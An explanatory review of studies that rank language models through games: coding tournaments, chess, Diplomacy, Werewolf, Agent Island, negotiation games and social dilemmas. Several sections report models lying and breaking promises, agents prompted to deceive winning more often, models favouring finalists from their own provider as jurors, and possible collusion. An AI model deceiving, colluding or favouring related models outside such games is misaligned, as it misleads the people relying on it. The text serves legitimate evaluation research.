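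*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking by February 2026. That month the platform added Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The top eight models on the poker ranking played a three-day knockout, with the final and the full ranking due on 4 February. A knockout is even riskier in poker than in chess, because the deal adds luck. By November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the ten-game ranking that Plomecka and colleagues describe. Google helps run the arena in which its own models compete, but it publishes the game environments and scaffolds, so outsiders can check the conditions.

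### Models that write the players

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote and maintained a program that played games for it. The six games included poker, RoboCode (tank combat), BattleSnake (snakes try to survive on a grid) and Core War (two programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory).

Each tournament had 15 rounds. In each round, both models had up to 30 turns to edit their code, and then the programs played each other. The models then received detailed logs of the games but could not see each other's code. Nothing else carried over to a model's next round except what it had written into its own files, including any notes on what it had learned. The model that won more rounds won the tournament.

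The eight models formed 28 pairs, and each pair played ten tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. The ratings below use the Elo scale, centred on 1200. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and all eight models date from that year.

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
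| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall but fourth in poker, 351 points behind GPT-5. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled their results, it kept first place overall about nine times in ten, so chance is unlikely to explain its lead. The choice of games might explain it. Averaged over the five games other than Core War, GPT-5's rating is 1432 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 1382, so GPT-5 would probably have ranked first if Core War had been left out.

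Models struggled to recover after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65 and 26 per cent. After five losses in a row, every model won the next round less than 15 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models fail to reconsider a losing strategy.

Part of the drop occurs simply because a model that has just lost a round is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. A model that wins every round against 70 per cent of its opponents and loses every round against the rest would win 70 per cent of its rounds overall but never win after a loss, because it loses only to opponents it can't beat. Comeback rates therefore reflect both this effect and any failure to adapt.

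The models' working records are better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read and label the records, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 88 to 94 per cent of a sample. Every model except the two Claudes made edits unsupported by the logs or tests in more than 65 per cent of its rounds. In over 17 per cent of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unfounded claims about why it had lost. It tested its changes in 56 per cent of rounds, while o3 did so in about a fifth. o3 still came third overall, so careful analysis can't have been the only way to produce a strong program.

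In a further experiment, three models could read the code their rival had used in the previous round. GPT-5 won 74.6 per cent of rounds, 7.8 points more than before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5.5. GPT-5 looked at its rival's code in only 12.8 per cent of rounds and Claude in 99.3 per cent, so frequent reading brought no obvious advantage. The three played only one another, so their win rates could not all have risen even if all three had learned a great deal.

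Yang and colleagues also ran 20 Core War tournaments with six players. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent in two-player tournaments. If winners were random, the figures would be 83 per cent with six players and 50 per cent with two. The observed figures are lower by similar amounts, about 35 and 32 percentage points, so the number of players alone may explain most of the difference. Only GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast 1 swapped places in the final order.

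### Rank and absolute skill

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating of 1641 shows that it wrote better Core War programs than seven other models, but not whether any of those programs were good. Yang and colleagues therefore built ladders from programs that people had written and published, 264 for Core War and 58 for RobotRumble, a game between teams of robots. They ranked the programs in each ladder by playing every one against every other.

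A model starts at the bottom with a copy of the weakest program and plays seven rounds against each opponent. To climb, it must win at least three of the seven, including the last. It keeps its code as it goes, and its score is the position of the highest program it beats, counted from the weakest. Three models played both ladders in one comparison, which recorded the best of three runs:

| Model | Core War rating | Core War ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) |
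|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models but climbed the ladder to within four places of the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating in both games and climbed least. In Core War, the order of these three models on the ladder is the exact reverse of their order in the main ranking, although Yang and colleagues describe the two as broadly consistent.

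Differences between the two tests might explain this. On the ladder, a model that passes 260 opponents has had 1,820 rounds to improve its program, compared with 15 in a tournament, and its opponents never change. A model that improves slowly but steadily could do well on the ladder but badly in a short tournament against a rival that is also improving. Using the best of three runs also favours models whose results vary a lot.

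Yang and colleagues also set Claude Sonnet 4.5 against *gigachad*, the best open-source program on RobotRumble's public ranking in October 2025, for 150 rounds of 250 games each. Claude revised its program between rounds while the human-written *gigachad* stayed the same, but Claude won none of the 37,500 games. The models' ratings did not show that Claude, which led a ranking of models, would lose every game to a strong human entry, or that the model ranked last in Core War could beat most human programs in that game.

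Much stronger coding models have appeared since. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a contest held in October, ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each played one another once, making 45 matches. They used the same simple scaffold as in CodeClash. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined late and played only five of the others, chosen to rank it in few matches. One side, Red, has to supply challenges for the other, Blue, and Blue wins automatically if a challenge is missing. Like the illegal-move rule in chess, this rewards a model for its opponent's failure, so the organisers also ranked the models on contested turns alone.

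### Learning from rivals between rounds

A model can learn a great deal during a tournament without rising in rank if its opponents also improve. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured learning separately from rank. Its agents write programs that play chess, bridge, Texas hold'em and gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. After each round, every agent receives the logs and all the entrants' code, then revises its own program. A tournament has four rounds, and the researchers repeated each tournament four times.

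They keep every version of every program and play the versions from different rounds against each other. This allows them to compare an agent's new program with its rivals' old ones. For each round after the first, they calculate

counter-adaptation = score of the new program against rivals' previous programs − score of the previous program against those same programs

and average the results. Suppose an agent scores 0.50 in round 1, and its revised program would score 0.70 against the programs it faced then. Its counter-adaptation is 0.20. If its rivals have improved just as much, it will score 0.50 again in round 2, and the ranking alone would suggest that it had learned nothing. CodeClash's comeback rates have this weakness, since both programs change between rounds.

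A broader measure, global learning, takes each later version's average score against all versions from all agents and compares it with the score of the agent's first version. Fu and colleagues also measure self-improvement as the correlation between the round number and a program's score against the agent's own other versions. This correlation reflects how steadily an agent improves, but not by how much. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give a perfect correlation of 1, as do scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

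### Can a contest saturate?

Google justified Game Arena partly by pointing to two problems with fixed tests. As models approach 100 per cent on a test, their scores no longer distinguish them, and a model trained on internet data may remember the answers. A contest gets harder as the opponents get stronger, and it has no answer key to remember. Fu and colleagues make a similar case, adding that tournaments, unlike fixed tests, don't need experts to keep writing harder questions.

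This argument is right that a contest has no maximum rating, but the game may still have a limit. Two programs that both played an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker would break even on average, so more matches would not separate them. Language models were far from that point in chess in 2025. The Top Chess Engine Championship requires an estimated rating of about 3000. Against an opponent at that level, o3, rated 1686, would score an average of about one point in 2,000 games.

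Memorisation is harder to rule out. Although an opponent can leave any line of play that a model has memorised, openings, standard strategies and whole programs are public, including the human entries on CodeClash's ladders. Fu and colleagues therefore add variants with altered rules, such as chess with a shuffled starting position, and subtract an agent's score under the normal rules from its score under the variant. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average score across the field is always 0.5. If every model had memorised normal chess and played the variant equally badly, all the differences would be zero, so the measure can show that one model relies on memory more than its rivals but not that they all rely on it.

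A model's result also depends on its scaffold. Yang and colleagues tested this in CodeClash by replacing their simple scaffold with one that had more tools, and no model moved more than two places on either ladder. This suggests that CodeClash's rankings don't depend heavily on the scaffold, although both scaffolds came from the same line of research and the programs were small enough to manage without special tools. Larger changes would matter more. For example, if the chess organisers had let models consult a chess engine, the results would mostly have shown which models used it.

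The dependence on which other models enter is harder to remove. Ratings compare entrants with each other, so if every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same. Fixed opponents, like those on a ladder, make progress visible, but they bring back the problems that contests were meant to avoid. Anyone can train a model on a published opponent, and a model that reaches the top of a ladder can't rise any further. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, was already in second place on the RobotRumble ladder.

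## Games of alliance, negotiation and deception, from 2022

Talking can decide a game with three or more players, whereas opponents in a two-player zero-sum game have nothing to gain from it. If three players are equally strong, any two can eliminate the third, but no player can eliminate another alone. Each therefore has to persuade another player to help, while expecting the alliance to end because only one can finish first.

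In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War, and a player wins by capturing enough of the regions marked as supply centres. On each turn the players talk, often in private, and then write orders that all take effect at once. They don't have to keep the promises they make. One unit attacking one defender fails on its own, but it succeeds with the support of a second unit, which may belong to another player.

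### Cicero

In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, the first AI system to reach human level in Diplomacy games where players converse. A planning system chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

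Those scores don't show whether Cicero won by talking or by planning. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, the three wrote ordinary English, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Messages about moves worked best, but gained only 0.2 supply centres over random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. But copies of one planner may be able to predict each other without talking, so this test could understate the value of talk between players with different planners.

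The researchers also ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, and the copies won 20. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. They averaged more supply centres than people did when playing each of the seven powers.

Cicero was less impressive at persuasion. Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they intended, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the receiver made the suggested move without having planned it. People succeeded with 21.1 per cent of their suggestions to other people, while Cicero succeeded with 10.9 per cent. But these players knew that a bot was present and became good at spotting it, so some may have discounted its advice. Cicero clearly planned better than its opponents, but how much its talk contributed to its results in the anonymous league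 is still uncertain.

### Language models play Diplomacy

Cicero had learned from records of human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a scaffold that lets general-purpose language models play without such training. The model under test played France in 20 games, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Games stopped in 1925, and the score was

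years survived + supply centres + years left, if the model won early

A model that survived all 25 years and held 12 centres without winning would score 37. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 40.6. Small models such as Mistral-Small scored about 31. Larger models generally did better, but instructions mattered too. With a new prompt that stressed attacking, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three.

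o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1 when all conversation was removed. Duffy and colleagues suggest that, when the models could talk, o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. But the significance levels they report imply that the increase could easily be due to chance.

Another language model, GPT-4o, picked out promises and checked them against the next set of orders. The table gives the share of promises each model broke over eight games.

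| Model | Support another's unit | Attack together | Defend or not attack | Stay neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3 | 74.4% | 62.3% | 34.1% | 25.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 76.0% | 78.1% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |

Duffy and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that models are beginning to recognise when a promise puts them at a strategic disadvantage, since they broke the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence could produce the same pattern, because a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write an order that matches its ally's move exactly. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. The judging is another reason for doubt, because GPT-4o agreed with itself only moderately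 across three settings, and such agreement can't show that its judgments were correct.

### Werewolf

Unlike Diplomacy, where players choose their allies, Werewolf assigns players to teams, and most of them don't know who is on their side. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the eight-player version used in Google and Kaggle's Game Arena. Two players are werewolves and know each other. The other six form the village team: four ordinary villagers, a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day the remaining players talk and then vote on whom to expel. The village team wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they match the number of players left on the village team.

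Kelly presents the game as a safe way to test how well a model deceives and how well it detects deception. The test requires a reasonably balanced game, but under common rules the village won 73.4 per cent of 500 games in which Gemini 3 Pro played every role. The seer could announce its role immediately and rely on the doctor's protection every night. The organisers barred the doctor from protecting itself, or the same player two nights running. They also ruled that a tied vote would expel nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. After these changes, the village's share of wins fell to 56.7 per cent.

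A raw win rate partly reflects which roles a model drew. If the village wins 57 per cent of games, for example, a model that is a werewolf in 35 per cent of its games has an expected win rate of 52.1 per cent, while an equally good model that is a werewolf in 15 per cent of its games has an expected win rate of 54.9 per cent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore calculate a separate win rate for each model in each role. They combine these rates in an imaginary three-player game like the one used for LiveBench, with roles in place of tasks.

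Eight models played 31,472 games. Gemini 3 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second, and both did well in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as seer, perhaps because they could not share what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini came last and was weak in every role. The full results contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average, so a cycle in a small tournament of this kind may be noise.

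A model's win rate in a role still depends on its teammates. To separate their influence, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare teams that differ in one member. For models a and b in a given role, they calculate

gain from replacing a with b = average of (team's win rate with b − team's win rate with a)

over all the teams that included a. (They print the subtraction the other way round, but this version fits their explanation of the results.) If one pair of werewolves wins 40 per cent of its games with a and 46 per cent with b, and another wins 50 and 52 per cent, the average gain is 4 points. Substituting Gemini 3 Pro for any other model improved the team in every role. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini were generally weak teammates.

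These averages show which models help a typical team, but not whether two particular models work unusually well together. The researchers tried to rank all 28 possible pairs but could not do so clearly, because nearly half the comparisons they needed had never occurred.

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a jester, who wins by being voted out. Suspicious behavior no longer points to a single hidden side, so players have to consider what each suspect wants. The jester won 60 to 70 per cent of the games, and the werewolves never won more than 20 per cent. When GPT-4.1 played the werewolves, they voted the jester out on the first day in 60 to 70 per cent of games, a basic mistake that gave it the win. The study had only 60 games, across three models with two settings each.

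### Agent Island

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, removed the teams altogether. The game resembles the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven players, all different models, which appear under random labels such as "Player PXBB". There are five elimination rounds:

1. In random order, each player chooses another for a private conversation.
2. Each player gives a speech to everyone about why it should stay.
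3. All the players vote in private, and the one with the most votes leaves.
4. Every player, including those already out, updates its notes on the game.

The last two players then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner. A player that betrays others to survive may have to ask them for their votes later.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45 per cent), whereas an average player would win one in seven. Its estimated skill on a Plackett-Luce scale was 5.64, compared with 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for GPT-5.3-Codex, two other OpenAI models. By these estimates, GPT-5.5 would finish ahead of GPT-5.2 about 64 per cent of the time.

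Murphy then checked whether jurors favoured finalists from their own provider (the company that made the model). Using only finals between models from different providers, the analysis compared how jurors from each provider and other jurors voted on that provider's finalists. This controlled for some providers' models being more popular with all jurors. On average, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other jurors to vote for a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8).

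| Finalist's provider | Extra support from its own jurors | Chance of so large a difference if there were no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.1% |
| Google | 10.4 points | 12.7% |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 12.4% |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 17.8% |

Only OpenAI's effect is clear on its own. Murphy found no detectable effect for Anthropic, but the data are consistent with an effect between about −2 and 9 points, so they don't show that Anthropic's models are impartial.

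This is a problem for the ranking, because Plackett-Luce ratings assume that opponents' identities don't matter. Suppose an OpenAI finalist faces an equally good rival. Each OpenAI juror backs the OpenAI finalist 65.7 per cent of the time, and other jurors are equally likely to back either finalist. The OpenAI finalist wins half its finals when the jury has no OpenAI models and 67 per cent when it has three. In the second case it looks about twice as strong as its rival, though neither has played differently. Murphy acknowledges that the results cast doubt on the scoring model.

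The bias probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead. OpenAI models filled about a fifth of the seats, so a typical jury would include one of them, which would raise GPT-5.5's chance of winning an otherwise even final from 50 to only 56 per cent. An effect of that size could change the order further down the ranking, where many estimates are close together.

Jurors didn't know which company had made a finalist, so they can't have voted on the name, but they may have recognised a familiar style. In a game log that Murphy prints, two players both warned against "disclosure-policing", and a third took the shared wording as proof of a secret bloc. The log omits the models' identities, so it's unclear whether the two shared a provider, but it shows that players can notice similar language and act on it.

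Jurors may favour related models without recognising them, however. Models with similar training may have similar ideas of a good argument, so a juror might prefer a related model's speech because it thought the speech was better. Related models may also find it easier to agree in private talks, become allies early on and reward each other at the end, in which case the votes would reflect how the finalist had treated the juror. The pattern could also be a statistical artefact, because the pool of models changed over time and the analysis adjusts for a finalist's provider but not for the particular model. If GPT-5.5 reached finals mostly when OpenAI models were common on juries, its popularity could look like favouritism.

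Evaluators could distinguish these explanations with further tests. If a neutral model rewrote every speech and the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause. If jurors favoured models from their own company only after talking to them privately, alliances would be more likely. Controlling for each finalist's popularity would test whether the preference is an artefact. Murphy has published the game logs, so others can try this without running new games. None of the explanations requires a plan to favour models from the same company, and the votes alone are not evidence of one.

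### Cooperate to Compete

In Diplomacy, a strong planner can win without persuading anyone, as Cicero nearly did. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler conquest game designed to make negotiation matter more. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret pair of regions to capture. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can send troops to help another player and can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but agreements are not binding.

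Forty people played 82 games, each against three language-model agents, and won 41.5 per cent. From the same starting positions, a mixed group of six models averaged 22.0 per cent, while the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 per cent. People promised troops in about one in 16 deals, while the mixed group did so in more than one in three. People kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements, compared with 70.2 per cent for the mixed group and 77.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. O'Neill and colleagues call people less reliable partners, but only the difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear.

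The researchers then changed one agent's behavior at a time, over 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more troops from others | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent that can't negotiate while its three opponents can is at a serious disadvantage. The harm from being excluded may differ in size from the benefit of negotiation when all four players can negotiate. The result for a single partner could be due to chance. The gains from harder bargaining and deception also depend on the opponents, since the four players could not all gain at once. In the experiment, deception helped against these particular agents, which accepted about two-thirds of their deals without a counteroffer.

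### Inferring deception from transcripts

A transcript can show that a player said one thing and did another. The player may have lied, changed its mind or given the wrong order by mistake. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to know what the player intended when it sent the message.

Other players' suspicions are a poor guide to deception. In the Cicero games, people marked their own lies, and recipients caught five of the 45 that people told one another. Human players thought that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. But an automatic check flagged broken commitments in about 0.8 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of the messages that people sent, though only about half of the flagged cases were real.

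Votes can also be a poor guide to what a player believes. In Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that nearly all models voted with the eventual majority, because standing out is dangerous. A player may have worked out who the werewolves are and still vote for someone else to protect its cover.

Cicero offers unusually good evidence because researchers can compare each message with the recorded plan behind it. With general-purpose models, they can inspect only the reasoning the models write before they act. From that reasoning, O'Neill and colleagues inferred that the mixed group of agents sent a deceptive message in 20.2 per cent of negotiations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31.2 per cent. If a model writes that it will hide its objective from Blue and then does so, the deception was probably deliberate. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty, because a model's written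 reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer.

Even clear deception may reveal little about a model's general tendencies. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Werewolf tournament, GPT-5 manipulated others at a steady rate of 93 per cent when it played a werewolf. But a werewolf that tells the truth about its role loses, so the figure mostly reflects how well GPT-5 played the part. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the instructions called the tool for private conversations "Collude", a name that did little to encourage honesty. O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless see a safety concern, because a harmless-looking game drew out deception that they say models would refuse if asked directly.

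Murphy cautions that Agent Island is a low-stakes game. The models received no reward for winning, and they might be more ruthless if they had more to gain, or more careful if real people could be hurt. Better evidence would come from replaying one moment many times with different incentives, which Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy software makes fairly easy. If a model made a false promise when lying was rewarded and stopped when it wasn't, confusion would be an unlikely explanation for the false promise.

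## Social dilemmas between language models, from 2023

Betrayal is easier to identify in social dilemmas than in Diplomacy, where a broken promise may just be a badly written order. In a social dilemma, each player makes one simple choice and knows the payoff of every outcome. Researchers began giving such games to language models in 2023, usually the two-player prisoner's dilemma. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the models mostly cooperated at least as often as people do, though GPT-4 never cooperated again once a partner had defected. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which Lorè and Heydari varied the story around the game, for example by making the other player a diplomatic counterpart or a casual friend. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the story, while those of GPT-4 and Llama 2 depended more on the payoffs.

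### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players starts with some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in:

payoff = tokens kept + multiplier × total contributions / N

With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, the results are as follows if each player contributes everything or nothing:

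| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | | 20 |

A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who put it there, so contributing nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes nothing, they each end with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have if everyone contributed everything.

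When people play repeatedly, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline as contributors notice the free riders. Allowing punishment can stop the decline. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, and nearly all of them eventually moved to the group that allowed them.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with language models. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of the two institutions and divided 20 tokens between itself and that institution's pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning institution could then pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. Agents saw what everyone had done, but the labels identifying them changed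 each round. The prompt explained the rules without giving the agents a goal.

The table compares older models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 14.9 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 98.5% |
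| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 28.0% |

People had averaged 18.3 tokens, about the same as Llama, but to enforce cooperation they punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. o1-mini mostly chose the institution where nobody could punish it, and wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini persisted under different game settings and with a prompt written as a story.

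Every reasoning model contributed less than every older one, but across its three rows, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. This is weak evidence, because the researchers could afford only one run each of o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview, and five of each of the others.

Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning more directly in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In their version, each of four players holds 100 points and contributes all or none of them, and the organiser doubles the pot. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 per cent of trials when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

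They then compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from five model families, again over 100 trials each:

| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | same model, extended thinking | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64 | same model, extended thinking | 0 |

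Claude hardly changed, so reasoning doesn't always lead to defection. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without it.

To test whether defecting more was simply better play, Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds. Four GPT-4o agents together earned 3,932 points, close to the 4,000 that full cooperation would have added to their starting points, while four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than its GPT-4o partners, but each o1 agent that replaced a GPT-4o agent lowered the group's total.

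### Contracts, mediators and reputations

These experiments mostly measured how willing models were to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, asked instead which rules make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, and told every model to maximise its own points. They used four dilemmas:

- A prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
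- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives it plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Both do well at $5, but each gains by naming $4, and the same logic leads them down to $2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing pays 10 each, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets nothing.
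- The last is a public goods game for three players.

The entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. They played in every possible combination, three times each, and each model made 8,586 decisions.

In the one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. The models that defected included Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, so reasoning alone can't explain the result. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models have written.

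The instruction to maximise points may matter as much. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's game but about 20 per cent in CoopEval's public goods game. In both games a contributor got back half of what it put in, but the group sizes differed, and Li and Shirado's prompt did not specify whether more rounds would follow.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

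A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. Delegating also protects a player from exploitation if the other refuses.

A contract moves points between players according to what they do. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1, so the dilemma disappears. The models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which proposal to use.

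The table shows the average payoff across all four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from an evolutionary simulation like Axelrod's.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
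| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the mixed population, though the margins for mediators (±0.08) and repetition (±0.14) overlap. Contracts and mediators both benefit from the vote, because the group needs only one well-designed proposal. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which largely explains why contracts did best. After selection had removed most of the weaker players, repetition did almost as well as contracts and mediators, without anyone to enforce an agreement.

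Individual scores under contracts are harder to interpret. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than a player scores under full cooperation, because contracts moved points to it from other players. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues call it overly nice. They also ranked the models by deviation ratings, which compare players without requiring a zero-sum game. The two Gemini versions ranked highest overall.

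Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation between rational players, though their proof for reputation requires the fuller records. The low scores for reputation therefore need another explanation.

If each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, four more rounds follow on average. Someone who exploits a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point in that round. If the partner then defects for good, the exploiter loses 1 point in each later round, or 4 points on average. When partners change, the victim can't retaliate, and the exploiter loses points only if new partners read the record and act on it.

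Strangers can also mistake punishment for cheating, because a player that defects to punish a cheat has that defection on its own record. The fuller records show whom the player was punishing, but the models did worse with them.

The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Defection therefore spread from one pair to the next, cooperating brought little in return, and cooperation broke down. Under reputation, the models cooperated less when future rounds were more likely, although this should have made cooperation more attractive.

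Other experiments had different results. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 61.9 per cent of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5 per cent with partners of bad reputation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people's cooperation fell from 56.1 to 28.5 per cent when partners changed, while several models kept cooperating. The effect of changing partners on language models therefore varies, and CoopEval's result may apply mainly to models told to maximise their points.

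Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms like these could also support collusion. Price-fixing, for example, is cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense.

### Copies, similar models and labels

Two agents running on the same model may have more reason to cooperate than two strangers. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In their public goods game, two players received 10 points in each of 20 rounds. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, so no model actually played itself.

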